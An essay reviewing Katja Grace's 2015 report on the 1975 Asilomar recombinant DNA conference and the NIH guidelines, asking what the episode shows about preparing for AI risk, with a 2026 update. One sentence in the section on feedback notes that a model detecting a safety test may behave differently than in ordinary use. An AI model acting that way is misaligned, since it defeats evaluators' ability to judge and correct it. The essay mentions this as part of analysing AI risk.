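# Katja Grace's 2015 report on the Asilomar conference as a case of risk mitigation

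## The 1975 conference, the NIH guidelines and the report about them

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met in Pacific Grove, California, for the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules. They had to decide whether to resume experiments their field had voluntarily stopped the year before, and under what safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that paid for most of this research, turned their recommendations into detailed rules in June 1976. People concerned about other new technologies sometimes cite the episode as a case of scientists spotting a danger early and acting on it.

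In June 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI, published *The Asilomar Conference*, a 67-page report on the episode by its research assistant Katja Grace. Grace (2015) set out to determine how similar the conference was to present efforts to prepare for AI, whether it succeeded, and what else people working on such risks can learn from it. To judge the similarity, she checked for six features, such as novelty and early action, that arguably make AI safety work look unpromising. She chose them after talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities to donors.

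Berger was one of Grace's four interviewees. Two others, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, had organized the conference. The fourth, the Harvard geneticist George Church, did not attend it but has worked in the field since about that time. Grace also drew on scientists' own accounts and on *Genetic Alchemy*, Sheldon Krimsky's 1982 history of the controversy. Organizers are not neutral judges of their own meeting, but Krimsky was more critical and faulted its narrow scope. When MIRI released the report, it warned that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions. The endnotes fill more than half the pages and quote Grace's sources at length, so readers can check the main text against them. In a few places the main text needs correcting.

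### The technique and the feared accident

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual procedure. A biologist takes a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries alongside its chromosome, and cuts it open with an enzyme. The biologist uses the same enzyme to cut up DNA from another source, such as a fly, a frog or a person. When the two are mixed, some of the loops close with a foreign piece in them. Once an altered loop is put back into a bacterium, it is copied every time the cell divides. The foreign piece usually amounts to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA, so the result is still a bacterium, with perhaps one extra gene.

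Biologists mostly used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) because they knew it so well, but it also lives in the human gut. Some of them wanted to combine the bacterium with DNA from simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. If a laboratory worker swallowed a few bacteria carrying a tumor gene from the virus, the bacteria might settle in the gut or pass their plasmids to the bacteria already living there. The gene might then spread from person to person and cause cancer.

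Nobody had shown that this could happen, and some evidence was mildly reassuring. Early polio vaccines had accidentally carried SV40 into millions of people in the 1950s, and Singer (1977) reported in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that there was still no indication that it had made them ill. But that evidence concerned a virus in a vaccine, and biologists had almost no data on a viral gene multiplying inside gut bacteria.

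### From a phone call to a moratorium

Grace begins her summary in 1972, when Berg's group at Stanford joined SV40 DNA to DNA from *E. coli*, and she places the first objection after that. The objection came earlier, while the experiment was still a plan. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, dates it to June 28, 1971. (Donald Fredrickson later issued the guidelines as NIH director, so he too was writing about events he took part in.) Berg's student Janet Mertz had described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object to putting genes from a tumor virus into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues, and that autumn he told his group to postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

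He also asked Pollack to help him arrange a meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses. It took place in January 1973, also at Asilomar, so the famous 1975 conference was the second one. Grace, relying on Berg's recollection, puts the gap between them at about a year and a half, but it was two years.

Up to this point the technique was laborious and few laboratories could manage it. Then Mertz found that EcoRI, an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco, leaves "sticky" ends wherever it cuts, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to combine two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Someone in the audience said, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine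 Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss hazards. The next morning the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, and to publish the letter.

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on April 17, 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if the group had any guts it would simply tell people not to do these experiments. In July they more or less did. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an open letter with eleven signatures, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

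- **Type 1:** building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself.

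The signatories said that plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria should be "carefully weighed", because animal cells often contain sequences that also occur in tumor viruses. Unlike with the other experiments, they did not ask scientists to stop this work.

The moratorium covered two types of experiment. Grace's main text gives three, but her note 26 quotes Krimsky saying that the committee recommended postponing two and asked only for care with the third. The letter confirms this, since its authors close by urging colleagues not to begin "experiments of types 1 and 2". The scientists therefore halted much less than the whole field. They stopped the work that worried them most, but biologists remained free to continue the third type, which included experiments like those that had already put toad and fruit fly DNA into bacterial plasmids.

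The committee also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975.

### What the conference recommended

Berg chose the guests for that meeting, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed no stories until it ended. The sessions ran from February 24 to 27 and were often bad-tempered. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments and precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such restrictions. Singer stood up and asked him what had changed in six months.

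The participants discussed two kinds of precaution. Physical containment means the equipment, rooms and procedures that keep organisms inside a laboratory. Biological containment means using organisms so weakened that they should die outside it. Biological containment was not entirely new, but Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for it so forcefully that a group of participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying DNA into bacteria. This approach gave the scientists a way to restart work without relying only on physical containment.

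On the last morning the organizers presented a statement they had written overnight, and all but a handful of participants approved it. The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work go ahead behind suitable barriers. It sorted experiments into four grades of risk (minimal, low, moderate and high) and set precautions for each. The precautions for low-risk work included a ban on pipetting by mouth. High-risk work required air locks, showers on the way out, and host organisms that tests had shown could not keep growing outside the laboratory.

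The organizers also listed experiments that nobody should do yet. These involved DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten liters of a culture able to make something harmful. The organizers called all of these assignments provisional, and wrote that protection should be greater at the beginning and change as knowledge improved.

### From recommendations to NIH rules

NIH had already set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which Berg's group had asked for. The committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. Writing the permanent rules took another sixteen months.

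A subcommittee under David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist, prepared a first draft, and the RAC turned it into proposed guidelines at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Many biologists wrote in to criticize the result, and 48 of them signed a petition. Most of the letter writers thought the draft too lax, though some thought it too strict. Hogness was himself putting fruit fly genes into bacteria, which made his role a strong example for critics of self-regulation, in which members of a field write its rules. Time's *Doomsday* reported that his role particularly irritated opponents of the research.

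The RAC responded by giving the revision to a second subcommittee, led by Elizabeth Kutter of Evergreen State College. In December 1975, at La Jolla, California, the RAC compared the three versions line by line and voted on each item. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson describes this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure", which seems fair. He then dismayed the RAC's chairman by insisting on a public hearing, which NIH held in February 1976 with advisers from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental work.

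Fredrickson issued the NIH Guidelines on June 23, 1976. They applied from that day to NIH's own laboratories and to everyone working on its grants and contracts, and NIH (1976) announced that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced. The guidelines were not law, and the original version bound only research with NIH support, although other federal agencies later agreed to require it of the scientists they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies had no legal duty to follow the guidelines, but they mostly did, for reasons covered in a later section.

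### How the guidelines worked

NIH gave each permitted experiment two ratings, one for physical and one for biological containment. The physical scale ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added equipment such as safety cabinets for some operations. P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

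The biological scale for *E. coli* had three levels. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually establish itself in the human gut, with standard plasmids or viruses to carry in the new DNA. EK2 required researchers to weaken the bacterium or the carrier genetically and show by laboratory tests that the new DNA would rarely survive outside the lab. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The two scales were used together so that one barrier might hold if the other failed.

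The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement on the kind of experiment that Berg had put off in 1971, inserting DNA from an animal virus into *E. coli*. According to Singer, they required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so in practice a biologist needed a P4 laboratory, and there were very few of those. The Asilomar statement had asked only for weakened hosts and a moderate-risk laboratory, roughly P3, which is one level lower.

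Researchers could drop one level on either containment scale if they first purified the desired DNA fragment to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes. The reasoning was that a mixture is more likely to contain something nobody knows about. Inserting a random mixture of bird DNA, for example, required P3 and EK2.

NIH prohibited some experiments at any level of containment, on the grounds that the damage would be too great if the barriers failed. These included work with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and from certain tumor viruses, and with genes for the most potent toxins, such as botulinum. NIH also banned making plant diseases more virulent, giving microbes a drug resistance they did not acquire naturally if that could undermine treatment, and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. Cultures of more than ten liters that made harmful products needed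 a special exception from the RAC. Parts of the 1974 moratorium, mainly on type 1 experiments, thus continued as prohibitions, while most type 2 work was now allowed for anyone with a suitable laboratory.

The scientist in charge had day-to-day responsibility for assessing the hazard, training the staff and reporting accidents. A committee at the scientist's institution certified the facilities. The panels that already judged NIH grant applications then reviewed the safety plan along with the science. They referred a case to the RAC or to NIH staff only if they could not settle a disagreement with the applicant.

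### How NIH relaxed the rules, and what remained

NIH intended to start with strict rules, review them at least once a year and loosen them as evidence came in. Grace writes that the guidelines relaxed quickly as the risks subsided, which is true of the 1980s, but by Fredrickson's account they were "practically frozen" for the first two and a half years. He thought they needed revision within six months. In June 1977 specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. But NIH had written no procedure for changing its own rules, and was also dealing with two lawsuits, a series of bills in Congress and a long review by its parent department.

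The revised guidelines took effect on January 2, 1979. NIH lowered the containment for most experiments, exempted the least worrying ones and, perhaps more importantly, added a procedure for further changes. It also enlarged the RAC, which had begun with 14 scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public health or public attitudes. Talbot counts a revision roughly every three months from then until August 1982. These revisions added exemptions and reduced the requirements for advance approval.

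Grace's interviewees disagreed about how much of the NIH guidelines still applied in 2015. Berg told her that the guidelines on general recombinant DNA work "are gone" and that what remained mostly concerned putting such DNA into people. Church told her that every recombinant DNA experiment still had to go through RAC approval. Grace printed both answers in note 20 without resolving the contradiction.

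Neither interview was right. Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014), written for the university's researchers, says that compliance is mandatory at every institution with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research, so the general rules were still in force. But Church's version was not true even in 1976, when grant panels did most of the reviewing, and NIH had been exempting whole classes of experiments since 1979. The edition of the guidelines in NIH (2002) has a separate category for experiments that need RAC review before they start, so not every experiment needed it. Grace's summary, that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research, is closer to the truth than either interview.

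Berg was right about where the RAC's attention had gone. By the 1990s it worked mainly on gene therapy, and NIH came to doubt that it needed the committee even for that. In July 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the RAC, but that November it proposed cutting the committee from 25 members to 15 instead (NIH 1996). In 2019 NIH ended the RAC's review of individual gene therapy trials and replaced the committee with one that advises on new biotechnologies more broadly. NIH kept the guidelines and issued a new edition in 2024.

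## Was Asilomar like preparing for risks from AI?

### Berger's doubts

In 2015 very few people worked on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). But funders were becoming interested. That March the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of GiveWell, made these dangers a priority, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. When Berger shared his doubts with Grace, he was working for an organization that might fund AI safety work.

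She turned those doubts into six tests. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a page from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace went on to work, gives the reasoning behind them most clearly. The argument is that efforts to make AI safe have these features and very few successful past efforts have had them, so they will probably fail.

The weak point is the second premise, because successes could be rare for two reasons. People may often make such efforts and usually fail, which would justify pessimism, or they may hardly ever try. One success in two attempts and one in two hundred would both leave a single success on record, but they imply very different odds for the next attempt.

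A past effort that had all six features and succeeded would show that the features do not rule out success, though not that success is likely. Grace wanted to know whether Asilomar was such a case.

### How Asilomar did on the six tests

A risk passes the novelty test if the predicted event is relatively unlike earlier problems. Recombinant organisms were new, and biologists built them deliberately from a narrow set of ingredients, such as tumor viruses and gut bacteria. Most natural organisms are harmless, but nobody could assume the same of organisms made in laboratories. However, people had seen unfamiliar species arrive on new continents, and doctors would probably have responded to a new disease with gloves, quarantine and hospital beds. Grace judged the risk partly novel, but less novel than AI risk, where the scenarios include total unemployment and government by non-humans.

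Asilomar was not a case of low scientific concern, in which highly credentialed and credible scientists are not very worried. Krimsky wrote that the list of signatories of the 1974 letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Three of the conference's five organizers won Nobel Prizes: Baltimore later in 1975, Berg in 1980 and Brenner in 2002. Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, who were also eminent, voted against the organizers' statement. (Grace calls all three opponents Nobel laureates, but the Stanley Cohen who won in 1986 was a different biochemist.) Grace wrote that in AI, researchers rarely led the action on risk, and experts' public positions seemed more mixed.

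The arguments about recombinant DNA were clearly complex, meaning more complicated than, say, the basic physics of climate change. Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, argued from natural selection that if a new combination of genes gave bacteria an advantage in the wild, such bacteria would already be everywhere, so only laboratory workers were at risk. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, worried that gut bacteria with genes for digesting cellulose might use up the roughage in people's diets, and that more people might then get bowel disease, including cancer. Judging such arguments took knowledge of bacteria, viruses and epidemics, but Boyer later recalled that the participants had arrived knowing little about microbiology or infectious disease. Grace could not say whether the risk from recombinant DNA was easier or harder to evaluate than AI risk.

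A solution is specific if it would be worth little without the danger it addresses. Most of the Asilomar precautions fit that description. The moratorium held up promising research and had no obvious side benefit. Better physical containment was the exception. Many biochemists were entering the field with no training in microbiology, and some of them drew up liquids by mouth and tipped cultures down the sink, so teaching them safer habits made sense in any case. Grace found AI hard to compare on this point, because some of the work on AI risk, such as basic decision theory, has other uses and some does not.

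Grace's verdict on feedback is the most open to challenge. She defines low feedback as a one-shot response, rather than a repeated process in which people often learn how well they are doing. But most of her evidence is about the danger, not the response. Nobody can retrieve a microbe once it has spread, so scientists could not safely learn from accidents. Grace allows that people can also learn from an intermediate measure. For example, people who fear that climate change will stop an ocean current can track carbon dioxide without waiting for the current to stop. She found no strong example of such a measure for recombinant DNA.

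The survival tests for weakened (EK2) bacteria are at least one fair candidate for a source of feedback, since a laboratory can repeat them as often as it likes. The frequent revisions of the NIH rules after 1979 also gave scientists chances to correct course. So by Grace's own definition, the response was less of a one-shot effort than she suggests when she judges that feedback was limited.

Asilomar was clearly not a case of early action, in which people take the first steps at least fifteen years before they expect the danger. Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away because they were busy with what was already possible. All four grades of precaution, and the list of experiments to defer, covered work that biologists could already do. The organizers did mention large-scale industrial production as a longer-term concern, but that was close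 too, since insulin made with recombinant DNA entered human trials in 1980. Singer wrote in 1978 that predicting when science would achieve particular things was "a foolish exercise doomed to failure".

No one seems to have prepared earlier, either. Grace found no evidence that people had foreseen the technique many years ahead, and Baltimore said it took him completely by surprise.

Grace concluded that Asilomar closely resembled AI safety work in many ways, but not in scientific concern or early action. The lack of early action matters most. In 1974 Berg's committee could name the experiments it feared and ask colleagues who were planning them to wait. Someone acting fifteen years ahead has no experiment to postpone and must guess which techniques will exist. Asilomar is therefore decent evidence that respected scientists can organize quickly against a speculative danger that is hard to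 assess, but no evidence that anyone can do useful work on a danger fifteen years away.

### Szilárd and the search for better cases

Grace's next case study was closer to preparing for risks from AI than Asilomar was. In October 2015 MIRI published her report on Leó Szilárd, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, from April 2014, she had already asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, what Szilárd had hoped to achieve with a patent.

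Szilárd secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. According to MIRI's *New report* on the study, it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and the patent did neither. He had more success asking physicists to withhold sensitive results, which many agreed to do for a while.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) shows how fragile the effort to keep chain reactions secret was. When news of nuclear fission broke in January 1939, Szilárd planned to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about chain reactions, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the idea independently. Joliot-Curie's team decided to publish. In April, a week after the team's second article, German officials held a secret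 meeting on fission and started a nuclear project.

Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. This may not have made much difference, because the Germans ended up far behind the Americans for other reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the American program to accelerate later. Szilárd's case is therefore a much better test of Berger's argument than Asilomar, but the result is not very encouraging.

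AI Impacts then looked for more cases using the same six tests. It listed four, all about nuclear weapons: Szilárd's patent, his campaign for secrecy, the letter to Roosevelt, and H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs. Asilomar is not on the list, presumably because it failed two of the tests. Even the listed cases fit the tests loosely. Einstein and Szilárd wrote their letter only six years before the bomb, and AI Impacts was unsure whether Wells was trying to reduce the danger.

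The page assesses only how well each case fits, not whether it succeeded. So the search found no clear success, but it also found far too few attempts to show that such efforts usually fail. It therefore did little to strengthen or weaken Berger's argument.

### The same tests in late 2026

Grace made her judgments about AI in 2015, and newer evidence would change some of them. The last column of this table is an update, not her finding.

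| Test | Asilomar, according to Grace | AI in 2015, according to Grace | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Partial | Greater than at Asilomar | Little changed |
| Low scientific concern | No | More so than at Asilomar | Much less so than in 2015 |
| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes; estimates still vary enormously |
| Specific solution | Mostly, except for lab safety | Mixed | Mixed |
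| Low feedback | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Early action | No | Yes | Not for most work that starts now |

Scientific concern has changed a great deal, and Grace has collected some of the best evidence of this. She has led a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. They put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome that bad.

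By the autumn of 2026, senior people at AI companies were publicly warning that AI could cause human extinction. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with such a warning, the company's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the risk above 10 percent within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects this and some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

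This is much closer to the situation in 1974, when leading biologists warned of dangers in their own field. But people who choose to give an estimate are not a random sample. When the organizers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' figure.

AI experts also disagree about what to fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8 percent of them, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if they had picked at random. Berg's committee mostly feared one kind of accident, the escape of a harmful organism, and could point to two types of experiment to stop, but AI researchers have no equally short list.

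The other big change is that the danger seems nearer. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, notes that the date had been 2060 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. Even 2047 was more than fifteen years off. In a resignation post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon describes people at the companies who believe AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2015 conversation with Berger, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

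Not everyone expects AI to advance that fast. *Introducing LEAP* describes a wider panel of experts who predicted how the panel would answer in 2030. On average, they expected 23 percent of the panel to say that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario.

If the short timelines are right, someone who starts work on AI safety today is in roughly the same position as the biologists in 1974. But people who started in 2015 or earlier will have acted at least fifteen years ahead if the danger arrives around 2030. In that case, how much their work helps will be far better evidence about Berger's argument than anything that happened at Asilomar.

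Feedback has partly improved. Companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, and people use these systems every day, so some failures are noticed while they are still small. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also compares forecasts with results after a year. For the benchmarks most relevant to AI research, the median forecast was mostly accurate. Grace was looking for intermediate measures like these.

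How much tests of AI models help depends on how closely they match the real danger. A benchmark score measures what a model can do, not whether the precautions around it would hold, and a model that detects a safety test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Researchers also cannot cause a permanent loss of control in order to study it, just as biologists could not have released a dangerous microbe to see what happened.

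### How much one case can show

Grace picked Asilomar because people already cited it as a success. This biases the exercise, since famous precautions are likely to be ones that achieved something. Grace acknowledged that the case adds only one data point, and that the main actions at Asilomar were perhaps bound to look effective because she chose them for their importance.

Grace relies on the organizers' own accounts, but this does little harm to most of her six verdicts, and the most important one is among the best supported. The signatures and the Nobel Prizes are on public record. The verdict on early action depends more on memory, but Krimsky complained that the meeting covered only experiments the participants wanted to do, and the 1975 recommendations support his complaint.

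More cases would help. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until they can meet to sort out the issues. It counts at least two, and several other possible cases. Comparing them might show how often scientists manage to organize a pause, but we would not learn much about acting fifteen years ahead of a risk, because scientists who call for a moratorium are usually worried about current experiments.

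That would require a list of early efforts that included the failures, and failures of this kind leave few traces. When Grace asked George Church whether anyone in the 1970s had worried about deliberate misuse, he said that surely someone had, "but lots of people who think ahead get forgotten."

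## Did the conference succeed?

Grace asked five questions rather than giving a single answer: whether the danger was real, whether it was reasonable to fear it in 1975, whether the organizers achieved their immediate aims, whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger, and what else the conference changed. The answers can differ. For example, it is reasonable for a driver to wear a seat belt even if they never crash and it prevents no injury.

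### A risk that nobody could call zero

The danger of accidents was close to non-existent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Church told Grace that a real problem would take several mistakes at once, because someone would have to accidentally make a dangerous organism that could survive in the wild, and then release it. He did know of one case in which researchers combined mousepox virus with an immune-system gene, expecting a milder virus, and got a more harmful one.

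The scientists who called for the moratorium had not predicted a disaster. Berg said the members of his committee "believed the experiments probably had little or no risk", but that if anyone had asked them for a probability, "nobody could say zero risk". Grace argues that this counts in their favor, since people can sensibly prepare for a catastrophe they think is unlikely. She adds that colleagues who thought the risk was even smaller made the better forecast.

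Still, "not zero" cannot justify a precaution by itself, because no experiment has zero risk. Janet Mertz said she gave up her project because she did not want to be responsible for even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of something dangerous. Even if the danger were the death of everyone on Earth, a chance that small would amount to far less than one expected death. The risk had to be larger than that to justify the moratorium, but not very large, because the moratorium only delayed two types of experiment for about seven months. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing a million people, the death toll Mertz had in mind, amounts to a hundred expected deaths and would have been a good reason to wait. Berg's account gives no number, so it is hard to tell whether his committee thought the risk was close to that high.

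Scientists still disagree about whether the scientists at the time should have known better. Berg said that many of his colleagues now think so, because microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. He thinks the group overestimated the risk but was sensible to be cautious, because it had no data. Watson came to regard the whole effort as a mistake. Grace noted that the two sides may be answering different questions, namely whether the scientists reasoned badly from what they knew and whether they should have found out more. She left the matter open, but tentatively sided with the majority at the time, who thought the concern was worth acting on.

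Grace also wrote that she knew of no strong argument for safety that scientists should have seen in advance, but her notes include a possible one. In September 1974, five months before the conference, Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that bacteria were already recombining DNA all the time, even in the human gut. Berg's colleagues now cite essentially the same fact. The virologist Renato Dulbecco argued that laboratory *E. coli* would soon disappear from the intestine. Both men seem to have been right, but in 1974 these were good guesses that few of the people involved could check.

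The more serious criticism is that the organizers consulted too few people who could have assessed the risk. Krimsky faulted them for inviting few participants from the health sciences. A meeting of specialists like the one at Falmouth might have shown sooner that the K-12 strain was harmless.

### The immediate aims

The organizers achieved nearly all of their immediate goals. Scientists observed the moratorium, although Baltimore had doubted that such a small group could bring one about. Attendees agreed on recommendations, and most researchers followed the resulting NIH rules.

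Not all researchers followed the NIH rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) describes a breach at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified, apparently thinking that approval was enough. The laboratory discovered the error on February 4 but kept working with the clones into March, and destroyed them only later. Someone who spent time observing Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". No harm came of the breach, but if the danger had been real, precautions that researchers ignored would not have helped.

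### Would the precautions have worked?

Grace uses the term "counterfactual success" for whether the precautions would have prevented harm if the feared danger had been real. She uses an invented example to show why this is hard to answer. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm if an outbreak gave people a brief stomach ache, but if the first outbreak destroyed civilization, they would only raise the expected time until then from about one month to about two.

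The second result looks bleak because escapes are so frequent in the example. The same precautions do much more good at a lower rate, which Grace does not consider. With a 1% chance of escape each month, the chance of at least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Halving the monthly chance gives 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%. That is a large gain if an escape would be catastrophic, but it gets proportionally smaller as the work goes on. Over ten years, the chances are about 70% and 45%. Such precautions mostly delay an escape, so their value depends a lot on whether scientists use the extra time to find out how dangerous the work is.

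Grace did not know the real rate of escape. She suggested that someone might estimate it by counting how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after 1975, but did not attempt this herself. She concluded that the precautions would have helped somewhat, but that it is unclear whether they would have substantially reduced an extreme risk.

Biological containment also worked less well than its designers believed. Roy Curtiss and others weakened *E. coli* by disabling genes it needs to make an essential nutrient. Researchers supply the nutrient in the laboratory, but the bacterium should starve in a sewer. Church told Grace that ordinary *E. coli* in guts and sewers still make the nutrient, and that weakened bacteria can feed on what spills out when those cells break open. He and his colleagues tested this by breaking open wild cells alongside weakened strains, and the weakened strains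 survived.

Church had developed his own method of disabling bacteria, so he had a reason to look for faults in the older one. But the mechanism is simple and he tested it directly. His result also makes the survival tests in the NIH Guidelines less reassuring, because a strain that died in a test without broken cells could still survive in a sewer, where there are many. The weakened strains may still have been useful, since a bacterium that survives for a while may not spread. Church thought that Berg's planned hybrid would probably have died out in the wild even if it had been harmful.

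### Could the scientists have stopped dangerous research?

Grace also considered what the scientists would have done if they had thought the work much more dangerous. They could have moved many experiments into a stricter grade, and they had already ruled some out. But they had no precautions stronger than those for high-risk work, and their ban on a few experiments is weak evidence that they would have halted a large part of their field. Grace therefore looked for clues in how they made decisions.

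Grace found that scientists tended to judge their own experiments leniently. Berg said they readily acknowledged the risks of other people's work but not of their own. The zoologist Matthew Cobb (2025) gives an example in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Niels Jerne, an immunologist whom Berg invited to help organize the conference, told a magazine in August 1974 that his laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into a bacterium was "entirely harmless". Pollack admitted that he would probably have found an excuse too if his own research had needed the technique.

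Grace doubted that people's greater knowledge of their own experiments explained the differences, because a discussion among experts should then have settled them quickly. Berg is a partial exception. In *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Distillations podcast episode, he recalls that he would have taken the risk if it had been his alone, but doubted that he could decide for the people around him. But he stopped only after Pollack and other colleagues had objected.

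Scientists also had career reasons to keep restrictions light. The 1974 letter asked people only to be careful when putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. Baltimore later explained that the arguments against that work were more complicated, and the committee thought it would have trouble getting colleagues to accept a stronger request.

Some scientists went further and believed that nobody should ever constrain science. Grace found this troubling, since such a rule would protect even the most destructive experiment. Drawing on the historian Susan Wright's account of the tapes, Cobb describes how the dispute came up in the final session. Several participants tried to add a statement that some experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and Baltimore said that many people saw this as a question of free inquiry. Berg then proposed a compromise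 statement that there was "a class of experiments that should not be done at all" with the containment available at the time. Only a few people voted against it. The scientists had forbidden some research, but their wording allowed it to resume once containment improved.

The organizers had not wanted a vote on their statement. Their job was to report to the National Academy of Sciences, so they planned to present the text as their own, and they expected to lose if they put it to the participants. Then Brenner, one of the organizers, asked for a vote, and Berg agreed to a show of hands. The organizers won every vote, with no more than five or six people opposed each time. This is probably the best evidence in the group's favor, because the participants accepted restrictions that the organizers had expected them to reject.

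The organizers kept editing the text after the vote. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, thought the final version differed from the draft "in several significant respects". The organizers also refused to publish the full report of the working group on plasmids because they feared it would look like a minority report.

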